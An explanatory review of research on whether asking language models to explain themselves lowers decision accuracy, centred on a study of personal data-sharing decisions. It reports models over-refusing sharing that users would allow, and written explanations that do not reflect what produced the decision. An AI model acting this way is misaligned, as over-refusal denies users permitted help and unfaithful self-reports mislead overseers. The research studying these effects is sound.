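# The cost in accuracy of asking language models to explain their decisions

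## What is being compared, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, based on the text so far. Companies and researchers use these models to write and to make decisions, such as whether to release someone's data, which of two answers is better, or when to speak up in a conversation. A developer can ask the model to give reasons for its decision so that people have something to check. Writing the reasons can also change the decision, sometimes for the worse. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task, the model, and whether the reasons come before or after the decision.

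*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choices with a small example. A software assistant is opening a checking account for its user, and the bank asks for part of the user's social security number. The user has already approved the same bank's request for the whole number for the same purpose. The assistant must either share the digits or withhold them.

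In a direct decision, the model outputs only "share". In explain-first, it writes its reasons (the user gave this bank the full number before, and part of a number reveals less than all of it) and then outputs "share". In explain-after, it outputs "share" and then writes the same reasons. Papers use different names for these two orders. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), following Camburu and colleagues (2018), uses "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain", while *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) uses "rationale-first" and "answer-first".

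### Why the order matters

The model arrives at its decision differently in explain-first and explain-after, though the finished texts may look similar to a reader. Here *x* is the prompt, *r* the reasons, *d* the decision, and p(d | x) the probability of a decision given the prompt.

- Direct decision: the model draws *d* from p(d | x).
- Explain-first: the model draws *r* from p(r | x), then *d* from p(d | x, r).
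- Explain-after: the model draws *d* from p(d | x), then *r* from p(r | x, d).

In explain-first, the chance of "share" is an average over all the reasons the model might write, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the model focuses on the earlier approval in 70% of runs and then shares 95% of the time, while in the other 30% it focuses on identity theft and then shares 20% of the time. Explain-first then produces "share" in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 72.5% of runs, even if the same model would share in 90% when deciding directly. In explain-after, the model gives its decision before writing its reasons, so the reasons cannot change it.

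Putting the answer before the justification can raise or lower accuracy. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a vision-language system, which takes both images and text, used to pick one statement from several. Moving the answer ahead of the justification changed 39 of 500 answers: 29 went from wrong to right, eight from right to wrong, and two from one wrong statement to another. In contrast, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a prompt designed to make a model reason in steps stopped working when other instructions forced the conclusion to come first, because the model produced its conclusion before the reasoning that should have informed it.

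In explain-after, the reasons cannot affect the decision, but the request for them can, because the model reads it in the prompt before deciding. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models picked out evidence from a text and explained themselves in a specified language, with the evidence either before or after the explanation. They chose largely the same evidence in both orders (a mean overlap of 0.87, where 1 would be identical), which the paper takes as a sign that the language instruction affects the whole output wherever the explanation falls. The kind of explanation requested can also matter. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), conversational models choosing between risky options often chose less rationally when asked for a full mathematical explanation than when asked for one sentence.

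A fair comparison of orders therefore holds the rest of the prompt fixed. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses the same task description, answer format and scoring for both prompts and reverses only the prescribed order. Prompts for explain-after and a direct decision can't be matched as closely, because only one can include a request for reasons.

### Reasoning that the user does not see

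Many current models write a passage of reasoning before any visible output. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page in the company's developer documentation, describes how its Claude models restate the problem, try approaches and check intermediate results before responding. Developers pay for this text but never receive it in raw form. They can get a summary written by a different model, and with newer Claude models they get it only if they ask for it. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and supplies summaries only on request.

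It is difficult to measure how explanations affect accuracy because models may now reason even when they give no explanation. Developers cannot switch off the hidden reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and trying to do so returns an error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also reject the "none" setting. *Reasoning*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists the same restriction for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and for Google's Gemini Pro models. It also notes that GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning on a prompt they treat as easy, even when the developer has set the effort high. Experimenters therefore have to check the number of reasoning tokens (the units in which providers bill text) to know whether a model reasoned.

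When a model uses hidden reasoning *h*, even a direct decision comes from p(d | x, h). Explain-first then means the model reasons out of sight, writes reasons for the reader, and then decides. If accuracy falls, the loss comes from adding visible reasons to reasoning that took place anyway, so we learn little from it about how reasoning itself affects the decision. This matters for Flemings and colleagues' experiments because they included GPT-5. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page in its programming reference, states that OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 reason at medium effort by default and do not support "none".

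Hidden reasoning also weakens explain-after's guarantee that the explanation can't affect the decision. The visible explanation still comes after the decision, but the model reads the instruction to explain before its hidden reasoning starts, and it may work out part of the explanation there. Models that let users turn hidden reasoning off, such as Claude Sonnet 5, avoid this problem. OpenAI's documentation lists classification among the common uses of its "none" reasoning setting, and choosing between sharing and withholding is a classification task.

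### Traceable decisions and faithful explanations

A decision is traceable when a person can follow the path from the inputs to the outcome and check it. An explanation is faithful when it describes what actually produced the decision. Either property can be present without the other.

Suppose the assistant follows a fixed rule of sharing data whenever the user has already approved sending more sensitive data to the same recipient for the same purpose. Anyone can look up the earlier approval, apply the rule and get the same result, so the decision is traceable without an explanation. Suppose instead that a model shares the digits and adds that banks must verify their customers' identity. This explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model would have shared the digits with any recipient that called itself a bank and given much the same reason each time. A reader cannot discover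 this by reading the explanation more carefully. A decision can also be untraceable even when its explanation is faithful. For example, a model might truthfully report that it relied on a general impression of the user's habits, which leaves no step that anyone can check.

Flemings and colleagues require traceable reasoning from any assistant that handles personal data, and they argue that a language model's written reasoning often fails this requirement because it is unfaithful. Experimenters test whether reasoning is faithful by altering the inputs or the reasoning and observing the effect on the decision.

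Users and developers want different things from an explanation, and the law sets its own requirements. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) draws on a study in which 22 people tried a tool that rates websites' privacy policies. Participants found the model's explanations helpful, but some wanted passages from the policy to back up a rating and complained that the explanations of good and bad ratings sounded alike. Developers want to audit a system and find its mistakes. EU law also requires explanations of some decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment, although the information the assessment company gave her suggested very good credit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could demand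 an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The words "actually applied" require something close to faithfulness, which a fluent justification written afterwards would not obviously provide. The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it fits a refused contract much better than a few digits sent to a bank.

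### What counts as the right decision

Showing that explanations reduce accuracy requires an answer key. For privacy decisions, many researchers base the key on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) is an early statement of the theory. Under this theory, privacy is different from secrecy. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness shares sensitive information without losing privacy.

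The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters. In the bank's request, the data type is part of a social security number, the subject is the user, the sender is the assistant, and the recipient is the bank. The transmission principle, meaning the purpose or condition of the sharing, is the opening of a checking account. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) stresses that changing any parameter creates a new flow, which may breach a norm even if the old one did not. Sending the same digits to an advertising agency would be a different flow, as would sending them to the bank for a marketing survey. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) write in *Position* that the judgment is inconclusive if a description omits a parameter.

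Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object to how researchers have used the theory. They reviewed nine studies of language models and found that most had replaced its idea of privacy with an older one, such as keeping sensitive data from leaking, sharing as little as possible, or complying with a statute. The law can differ from social norms. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Test scores also leave out a further step in the full theory, which is to judge whether an established norm is itself legitimate by considering who gains and who loses, values such as justice, and the purposes of the setting.

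The objection affects what "accuracy" means in each experiment. A test can mark a model against a statute, against what most people in a survey accept, or against what one person chose. Flemings and colleagues describe every request by the five parameters but treat the individual user's answer as correct. Under the theory, that answer is a preference, because norms belong to a social context and not to a person. It is still a reasonable standard for a personal assistant, because a user may refuse a flow that nearly everyone else would allow.

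### Precision, recall and the cases left out

Once the key is settled, the usual measures are precision and recall. For decisions to share, precision is the fraction of the requests granted that the user would have approved. Recall is the fraction of the requests the user would have approved that the assistant granted. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

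which stays low if either is low. The same arithmetic gives a separate F1 for decisions to withhold. Flemings and colleagues report both, and read a high F1 for sharing as a sign of usefulness and a high F1 for withholding as a sign of privacy protected.

Some systems can also pass a request to the user instead of deciding it. Coverage is the share of requests that the system decides itself. F1 is easy to misread when systems differ in coverage. In an invented example, the user would approve 50 of 100 requests and refuse the other 50, and 40 of the 100 are hard. One assistant decides all 100. Another makes the same decisions on the 60 easy requests and passes the 40 hard ones to the user.

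| | Decides all 100 | Passes on the 40 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| User would approve, assistant shares | 40 | 28 |
| User would approve, assistant withholds | 10 | 2 |
| User would refuse, assistant shares | 10 | 2 |
| User would refuse, assistant withholds | 40 | 28 |
| Passed to the user | 0 | 40 |
| Precision for sharing | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Recall for sharing | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| F1 for sharing | 0.80 | 0.93 |
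| Coverage | 100% | 60% |

The second assistant's F1 is 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the first, although it gets no request right that the first got wrong. The first assistant would also reach 0.93 if it were scored on the same 60 easy requests. How undecided requests are scored matters just as much. If the 20 approvable requests that the second assistant left undecided counted as misses, its recall would drop to 0.56 and its F1 to 0.70. Flemings and colleagues exclude undecided requests from F1 and report the number of decisions alongside it, so readers need to consider both figures together.

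F1 can also change when a system's operating point shifts, meaning that it chooses one answer more readily, even if it is no better or worse at telling the cases apart. On the 100 requests above, an assistant that grants every request without reading it scores 0.67 for sharing and 0 for withholding. One that chooses at random, with equal probability, scores about 0.50 on both. Neither can tell a good request from a bad one, but the first scores 17 points higher on F1 for sharing. Writing reasons before a decision could also shift the operating point, for instance by making a model more cautious on all requests. Such a shift is the more likely explanation when F1 falls for sharing and rises for withholding. To confirm it, an experimenter needs to know how strongly the model favoured each answer on every request, and can then compare the two prompts at several thresholds.

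## Personal data-sharing decisions: the test that found a cost

The bank example comes from a paper that Flemings and colleagues first posted in December 2025. It introduces ARIEL, a system that uses fixed rules to derive each sharing decision from the user's earlier ones. To show why they wanted rules, the researchers measured how well language models make the same decisions alone. In one part of that work, they had the models write their reasons first, a method usually called chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. They report that this made the models less accurate when working from a user's own past decisions.

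### The task and the data

The model must predict how a particular person would judge a single request. It receives the request described by the five parameters of contextual integrity and outputs "appropriate" (share) or "inappropriate" (withhold).

Flemings and colleagues scored the model against users' own answers from two existing surveys. The larger survey, by Abdi and colleagues (2021), asked 1,730 people about voice-controlled smart home assistants. Each person rated about 180 scenarios from 1 (strongly unacceptable) to 5 (strongly acceptable). In one scenario, the company behind the assistant sends the content of the user's email to the user's partner, who reads emails on the user's behalf. Flemings and colleagues counted 1 and 2 as inappropriate, counted 4 and 5 as appropriate, and dropped the neutral 3s. They then picked 500 people at random and took 70 answers from each, giving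 the model 60 as a history and holding back 10 as the test. Users had approved 1,765 of the resulting 5,000 test requests and refused 3,235.

The second survey, by Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2016), covers student data. One question is whether a professor may send grades to the parents of a student who is doing badly. Each of the 451 respondents answered 88 or 89 questions with yes, no, or one of several options for saying that the question made no sense. Flemings and colleagues dropped the last kind of answer, which left 302 people with at least 70 answers each. They split each person's answers the same way, which gave 3,020 test requests (1,378 approved, 1,642 refused).

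The "history" in both cases is a random part of a questionnaire, so it contains no changes of mind over time. The surveys also did not ask people to imagine an AI agent acting for them, and Flemings and colleagues note that preferences can shift when an agent makes the decision. The scores may therefore not predict how well a real assistant would perform. These limitations matter less when comparing two prompts on the same requests, because both are scored against the same answers.

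### Four prompts without written reasons

The models first made direct decisions, under four prompts that differ in what the model has to go on.

- Zero-shot (meaning without examples): the model judges the request from its own knowledge of general privacy norms.
- Privacy norms: the prompt adds a list of common norms that the surveys' own analyses had identified. The smart-home list has 13 entries and all of them mark something as inappropriate, such as sharing bank account details or sending anything to an advertising agency.
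- In-context learning (ICL): the prompt contains the user's 60 past judgments, and the model infers the user's preferences from them without any retraining.
- ICL with "undetermined": the same, except that the model may output "undetermined" if it cannot judge the request confidently. An assistant would pass such a request to the user.

Every prompt required the model to return only a short machine-readable record containing its judgment. The table gives the smart-home results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the two models that Flemings and colleagues later tested with CoT. F1 scores are out of 100.

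| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro: F1 sharing | F1 withholding | Requests decided | GPT-5: F1 sharing | F1 withholding | Requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.4 | 75.8 | 5,000 | 27.1 | 78.3 | 5,000 |
| Privacy norms | 59.1 | 71.5 | 5,000 | 58.4 | 71.1 | 5,000 |
| ICL | 81.8 | 91.0 | 5,000 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 5,000 |
| ICL with "undetermined" | 82.4 | 92.2 | 4,613 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 4,921 |

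The zero-shot scores are poor. A system that approved every request would get an F1 score of 52.2 for sharing, and one that refused every request would get 78.6 for withholding. Neither model reaches either figure. Each model's approval rate can be estimated from its two F1 scores and the known numbers of requests that users approved and refused. GPT-5 approved about 530 of the 5,000 requests under the zero-shot prompt, while the users approved more than three times as many.

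With the list of norms added, Gemini approved about 2,340 requests, up from about 1,470, but it got no better at telling good requests from bad ones. F1 for sharing rose by almost ten points, while F1 for withholding fell by four, and the same arithmetic gives an overall accuracy of about 67% before and 66% after. The list contained only prohibitions, which probably made whatever was not on it look permitted.

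The user's own history helps far more than either kind of general norm. With ICL, Gemini decided about 88% of requests correctly. In about 410 of its roughly 600 mistakes, it refused a request the user would have allowed, and in the other 190 or so, it approved one the user would have refused. So Gemini was already somewhat too cautious before anyone asked it for reasons.

The education requests were harder. With ICL, Gemini scored 69.9 for sharing and 80.8 for withholding. When it could also answer "undetermined", these scores rose to 75.5 and 87.2, but it decided only 2,325 of the 3,020 requests.

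### What happened when the models wrote reasons

The CoT test used the explain-first order. Flemings and colleagues cite earlier findings that CoT affects how much private information models leak. They ran this comparison on the smart-home data and show the results in a bar chart of three of the four prompts, leaving out plain ICL. Neither the bars nor the text give numbers, so only descriptions of the results are available.

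They describe most of the changes as negligible. The exception among the general-norm prompts was zero-shot with Gemini, where CoT considerably improved one F1 score and worsened the other. They don't say which improved. The list of norms also moved the two scores in opposite directions, and here too the pattern suggests that the model became either more willing or less willing to share across the board.

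Zero-shot scores can also jump because they rest on fewer separate answers. The zero-shot prompt contains nothing about the user, so the model needs to judge each distinct request only once, and its answer counts for every user who faced that request. The smart-home data contain 825 distinct requests, each faced by about six users on average, so if CoT reverses one answer, about six test results change together. The ICL results rest on 5,000 separate prompts and should be steadier.

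Flemings and colleagues report that adding chain-of-thought (CoT) to in-context learning (ICL), with or without the "undetermined" option, "consistently hurts their performance". They conclude that asking a model to explain itself can make its privacy judgments worse. A bar chart shows the results for the version with "undetermined", but for plain ICL the paper offers only the quoted statement.

This is hard to reconcile with the chart's caption, according to which CoT generally has a negligible impact on privacy judgments "across both models". Both statements could be true if the loss was small but occurred every time. A drop of one or two points would barely show on the chart, whose axis is marked every 20 points. If so, the experiment is decent evidence that written reasons did not help, and weaker evidence that they did harm.

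It is also unclear whether a loss of that size is more than chance. With 5,000 requests, sampling error alone puts a margin of roughly one and a half points either way around an F1 of 82, and the main results table gives one score per condition with no margin of error. Running both prompts on the same requests allows a much more sensitive test, counting how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Flemings and colleagues do not report these counts. The HALDETECT paper, on choosing between statements about images, gave them for only 500 answers, which was enough to show a clear direction.

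### Twenty wrong decisions

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read the written reasoning behind 20 incorrect judgments. Gemini made all 20 on the smart-home data, using CoT and ICL with the "undetermined" option. The researchers sorted the errors into three types.

| Type of error | Number | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Preference misalignment | 14 | Treated two recipients, data types or purposes as equivalent when the user did not |
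| Default to inappropriate | 5 | Found no past approval that applied, and refused when it could have answered "undetermined" |
| Contradictory history | 1 | Followed a past judgment that conflicted with the user's answer to the test request |

In the example of preference misalignment, the user had allowed the assistant to share contacts with close friends and with parents for looking up contact details. The new request differed only in that the recipients were housemates. Gemini wrote that housemates are a similar type of recipient, so the request was likely to be appropriate. The user had judged it inappropriate.

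The procedure is sensible. Gemini found past requests that differed from the new one in a single parameter and assessed whether the difference mattered. Flemings and colleagues note that it did this without being told to, since the prompt only included an instruction to look for patterns. Its mistake was the premise about housemates. Many people trust their parents and close friends with things they would keep from a housemate, and the two approvals don't show whether this user is one of them.

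Writing the premise down could make the decision worse. Suppose the history also contains a refusal to let housemates see the user's voice command history (this part is invented). In a direct decision, all 60 judgments can influence the answer at once, including that refusal. The model might put the probability of "appropriate" at 40%, so it would usually withhold the data, which is the correct decision. In explain-first, the model starts by writing a sentence about the closest precedents. It leaves out the refusal, which differs from the new request in both data type and purpose. The sentence mentions friends and parents and ends with "likely to be considered appropriate". After that, the probability of "appropriate" might be 95%. The refusal is still in the prompt, but "inappropriate" would now contradict the words immediately before it, and a model trained to produce coherent text will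 rarely write that.

In the notation of the previous section, p(d | x) slightly favoured withholding, while p(d | x, r) put nearly all the probability on sharing. The model stated a guess about one user's housemates as fact, and its decision followed from that statement. Flemings and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally, with the model making wrong assertions about the user's preferences that carry through to its final judgment.

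In the five errors of the second type, Gemini instead erred towards refusing. In the example given, the user had consistently approved sharing email content with advertising agencies for personalised ads when some safeguard was in place. Gemini wrote that the new request was inappropriate because it had no safeguard, but the user had approved it. The user's history gave little indication of what they would decide without a safeguard, which is the situation the "undetermined" option is for. Flemings and colleagues attribute these errors to a built-in conservatism about sharing information. This is consistent with the direct decisions, in which Gemini also refused too often.

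The remaining error may come from the user's inconsistency rather than a mistake by the model. The user had refused to share bank account details with business and finance "skills" (apps that run on the assistant) for making transactions. The test request was identical except that it gave no purpose. Removing the purpose should make a request less acceptable, so Gemini refused, as did ARIEL's rules, but the user had approved it. People fill in long questionnaires inconsistently, and a model that applies a consistent policy will be marked wrong when they do. Only one case in 20 was of this kind, which suggests that inconsistency accounts for little of the total.

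### Does the error analysis explain the loss?

The analysis shows what the mistakes looked like under CoT, but it cannot show that CoT caused them. Flemings and colleagues sampled from all of the wrong answers, and Gemini made about 600 mistakes on these requests even with plain ICL. If CoT added 100 more and corrected none, only one in seven errors would be new, or about three in a random sample of 20. Gemini would have got the other 17 wrong anyway, perhaps by making the same false comparison without writing it down. The requests that Gemini got right with plain ICL and wrong with CoT are the informative ones, but the study did not separate them out.

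Some of the errors probably come from a lack of information. Flemings and colleagues also read 20 of ARIEL's mistakes, and half arose because it had ranked recipients or other values wrongly, typically when a value such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice in the user's history. If a rule-based system also makes these mistakes, they are at least partly due to having too few examples, which would affect a model with or without written reasons.

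Using the traces as evidence is also questionable, since Flemings and colleagues themselves regard written reasoning as often unfaithful. The sentence about housemates might justify a decision that the model had already reached in some other way. Deleting or rewriting the sentence and having the model decide again would help show whether it did, but they did not try this. With only 20 cases, a count of 14 is also compatible with a true share for preference misalignment of anywhere from about half to about 85%.

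### Was the comparison a fair one?

Both models probably reasoned in the supposedly direct condition as well, because developers cannot switch off hidden reasoning in GPT-5 or, it appears, in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flemings and colleagues call these "reasoning models" but report no setting for hidden reasoning. The ICL prompt makes the two conditions even more alike, because it includes a section headed "Step-by-Step Instructions" even without CoT. The steps are to look for patterns across all five parameters in the user's history, then compare the new request with them. A model with hidden reasoning can follow those steps before it outputs its one-word judgment.

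Any loss therefore comes from adding written reasons to hidden reasoning, which is still useful to know when building an assistant on such a model. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has no built-in hidden reasoning, so it would have been a cleaner test of the effect of reasoning itself. Flemings and colleagues ran it with all four direct prompts but left it out of the CoT chart. They print the direct prompts in full in their appendix but don't print the CoT prompts, so readers can't check whether the step-by-step instructions stayed in or whether anything else changed along with the request for reasons.

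The "undetermined" option also complicates the comparison, because Flemings and colleagues do not report coverage for the CoT condition. Suppose that writing reasons led Gemini to decide all 5,000 requests instead of leaving out 387. The extra requests would mostly be difficult, so F1 would fall even if every other answer stayed the same. In the direct condition, plain ICL scores 0.6 points lower for sharing and 1.2 lower for withholding than ICL with "undetermined", so a change in coverage could plausibly account for about a point. The five "default to inappropriate" errors support this possibility, since in each case Gemini made a decision when it could have answered "undetermined". If CoT instead made Gemini decline more often, the requests it did decide would be easier, and the chart would understate the harm.

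Greater caution is another possible explanation. Gemini already withheld too often, so becoming stricter could lower F1 for withholding as well as for sharing. A fall in both scores would therefore not prove that the model had become worse at telling requests apart. Results for plain ICL, where the model must decide every request, would at least rule out differences in coverage, but the chart omits them.

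The final version of the paper, published in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* in 2026, leaves these questions open. Its paragraph on CoT is almost identical, the caption still describes the effect as negligible, and it adds no figures for the size of the loss or the number of requests decided. A better test could use the 5,000 smart-home requests and the 3,020 education requests, which are already public. It would require a decision on every request and run a model under both prompts with its hidden reasoning switched off. Counting the answers that changed in each direction would give the size of the loss in accuracy, and reading those that went from right to wrong would show how often a sentence like the one about housemates caused the error.

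## Tasks on which written reasoning hurts, and tasks on which it helps

Flemings and colleagues reported a consistent loss of accuracy only when the model had the user's past judgments to learn from. Other researchers have measured the same kind of loss in more detail on tasks unrelated to privacy, where the prompt also contains examples and the model must work out what they have in common. Written reasoning clearly helps on other tasks, especially mathematics and logic. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model has to discover a rule or only apply one it already has.

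### A pattern that is easy to match and hard to state

Suppose a user cares about five conditions when deciding whether to share data: the user knows the recipient, the request gives a purpose, the recipient will delete the data, nobody else will see it, and the recipient will ask again next time. The prompt contains ten past requests. Five met all but one condition, a different one each time, and the user shared the data. The other five met only one condition, again a different one each time, and the user refused.

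A new request meets the first three conditions but not the last two. The most similar requests the user approved match it on four of the five conditions, while the most similar refusals match it on only three. Comparing whole requests therefore leads to sharing, which is correct because the user in this invented case shares whenever at least three conditions hold.

If the model must write its reasons first, it will probably look for a condition that explains the user's choices. The rule "This user shares when nobody else will see the data" fits eight of the ten examples and leads the model to withhold. Each of the other four conditions also gives a rule that fits eight examples. Three of the five rules lead to sharing and two to withholding, so a model that picked one at random would get this request right 60% of the time.

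A model that tries the conditions one at a time will not find the true rule, even though the rule fits in one sentence. If the user also cared about some conditions more than others, the rule would be a weighted sum, which nobody would naturally write in a sentence. A model that decides directly doesn't have to commit to a single condition before answering, though it may not compare whole requests either.

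### Nine tests of learning from examples

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 problems from nine existing datasets. Most prompts showed two to 14 inputs with their outputs, all following one rule, and then a new input. The model had to produce the matching output, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The examples contained no reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the models.

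| Dataset | What the model does | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transforms a grid of symbols | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| MiniARC | The same, with smaller grids | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| 1D-ARC | The same, with a single row | 41.3 | 34.9 |
| RAVEN | Fills in the missing symbol in a set of rows | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| List Function | Turns one list of numbers into another | 44.6 | 38.8 |
| SCAN | Turns commands into sequences of actions | 62.8 | 60.0 |
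| MiniSCAN | Translates between invented languages | 20.9 | 17.2 |
| COGS | Turns sentences into a formal notation | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| SALT | Translates English by rules for words and their order | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Direct answers scored higher than CoT answers on all nine datasets, by 5.1 percentage points on average. CoT lowered the score in 126 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions include GPT-4o-mini, which gained 6.4 points on SCAN, and DeepSeek-V3, which gained 3.4 on List Function.

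On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as the number rose from three to 15. Flemings and colleagues put 60 past judgments in each prompt, so the loss there would be substantial if the same trend held. The comparison is loose, though, because a user's privacy judgments need not follow any single rule. The model also only has to choose between sharing and withholding, whereas Zheng and colleagues' puzzles require it to construct a whole grid or sequence.

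More elaborate reasoning prompts did even worse. Scores were 8.0 points below direct answering with ReAct, which has the model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, and 9.6 points below with Tree-of-Thought, in which the model imagines three experts discussing the problem. Formatting may explain some of this. Mistral Small 3 solved 47.5% of the 901 puzzles in 1D-ARC when answering directly and none with ReAct, which suggests that the scoring program could not read its answers. Plain CoT caused no drop that large, but Gemma 2 27B's fall from 16.6% to 1.1% on RAVEN may also reflect a formatting problem.

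### Why written reasons get in the way

Zheng and colleagues found evidence for two causes. The written reasoning separates the examples from the answer, which makes it harder for the model to continue the pattern. It also often contains a wrong rule.

To isolate the effect of separation, the researchers had six models write irrelevant text before answering, either reciting Shakespeare's sonnets or counting down from a number as high as 400. This filler ran from about 150 to 1,200 tokens, while real reasons usually take 150 to 500. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer. In another experiment, they took the reasons a model had written, removed any conclusion, and placed them ahead of the examples. Accuracy rose well above ordinary CoT but stayed below direct answering.

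Both results suggest that distance does some harm, although reciting a sonnet may also distract a model in other ways. But distance cannot account for the whole loss, because on MiniARC and COGS, models did better after reciting filler than after reasoning about the problem, even when the filler was longer. The content of the reasoning must also have lowered accuracy.

The researchers then split the reasoning into two steps, using List Function and MiniSCAN. In one prompt, they asked the models to state the rule behind the examples. In another, they gave the models the correct rule and asked them to apply it to a new input. The models were consistently better at applying rules than at finding them.

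The models also often reached the right answer from a wrong rule. In one List Function problem, the correct rule was to keep everything after the first zero, so the list [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] should become [53, 40, 93]. Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the function picks out numbers that are smaller than the number before them, skipping zeros. It also wrote a short program for this rule, which would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40]. But it then gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93], so it evidently hadn't used its own rule.

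The MiniSCAN results suggest that this was common. With CoT, models answered 16.7% of the problems correctly, but they correctly found and applied the rule in only 5.3% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model writing out its reasons still matches patterns as it would in a direct answer, and that this often leads it to the right answer despite a bad rule. On this account, CoT does worse overall because the wrong rule sometimes determines the answer and because the added text weakens the pattern matching.

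Among the problems that CoT got right, cases where the direct answer was correct and the stated rule was wrong outnumbered the opposite cases by 7.5 to 1 on List Function and by 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. This further support is weaker than it seems, because if a model answers correctly more often than it states the correct rule, the first kind of case will be more common even when direct matching played no part in the CoT answer. Individual cases like the list of numbers are more convincing, because there the written rule leads to a different answer from the one the model gave.

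### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

Psychologists had already found that giving reasons can make people's judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students rate strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those who just rated them. One explanation is that people settle on reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be the reasons behind their preference.

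In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used research on tasks where thinking in words makes people do worse to predict where chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning would fail. They adapted six of these tasks and compared models with and without CoT. On three of them, models did clearly worse with CoT.

The task most like a privacy decision was a test of artificial grammar. The model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules, then judged whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Guessing would score 50%. Six of the other seven models tested both ways also did worse with written reasoning, by about two to nine percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

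Another test shows how a plausible rule can keep a model from finding the right answer. Models had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. They went through the list up to 15 times and received the correct label after every guess. One feature predicted the label in 80% of cases, and each vehicle also had its own licence plate. Since the earlier vehicles, guesses and corrections stayed in the prompt, the model could look up a plate and copy the correct label.

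With direct answers, GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get all ten right. With CoT it needed 12.5, and often it never got all ten. Its score levelled off at about eight, which is what a model gets by relying on the 80% feature and missing every exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 passes with direct answers and 6.4 with CoT. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told models to match licence plates, CoT did as well as direct answering. The models could reason to the right labels once they knew which feature to use, but without that instruction they looked for a general rule.

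The third failure was in face recognition. People also get worse at picking out a face later if they have described it in words. All six models tested scored lower with CoT, though one model's drop could have been due to chance.

On the other three tasks, the results were mixed. In one, models judged whether two statements contradict each other, such as "if A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". On one set of these pairs, CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. In another, models picked the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. CoT raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly best, and from 50% to 62% when the choice was close. CoT made no significant difference on the third task, which was about tilting glasses of water.

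People do badly on the apartment task because they cannot remember so many statements, whereas a model has them all in its prompt. The model can already classify a sunny living room as good and a noisy street as bad, so it only has to add up the points, and written reasoning helps with that. In the grammar and vehicle tests, it must first work out what matters. Zheng and colleagues found the same contrast between applying a rule and finding one.

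Sprague and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which compared results across many tasks and found that the gains from CoT came mainly from mathematical and symbolic reasoning. Liu and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that performance in other areas, such as text classification, can fall. In mathematics and formal logic, the rules are known in advance, and writing out intermediate results lets the model work through steps it could not complete in one go.

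Liu and colleagues also checked whether the psychology research had helped them find failures. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected, and no sample had an average loss as large as that on the six tasks Liu and colleagues tested. The research on people is therefore a useful guide to where CoT may fail. But the losses were large because the researchers looked for tasks where CoT would fail, so these losses do not show how much accuracy CoT would lose on a typical task.

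### Models trained to reason

Most of these results come from models without special training in reasoning. On MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, Zheng and colleagues also tested three models that reason at length before answering. These models' average accuracy ranged from 13.5% to 26.8%, compared with 22.5% to 28.4% for four ordinary models answering directly.

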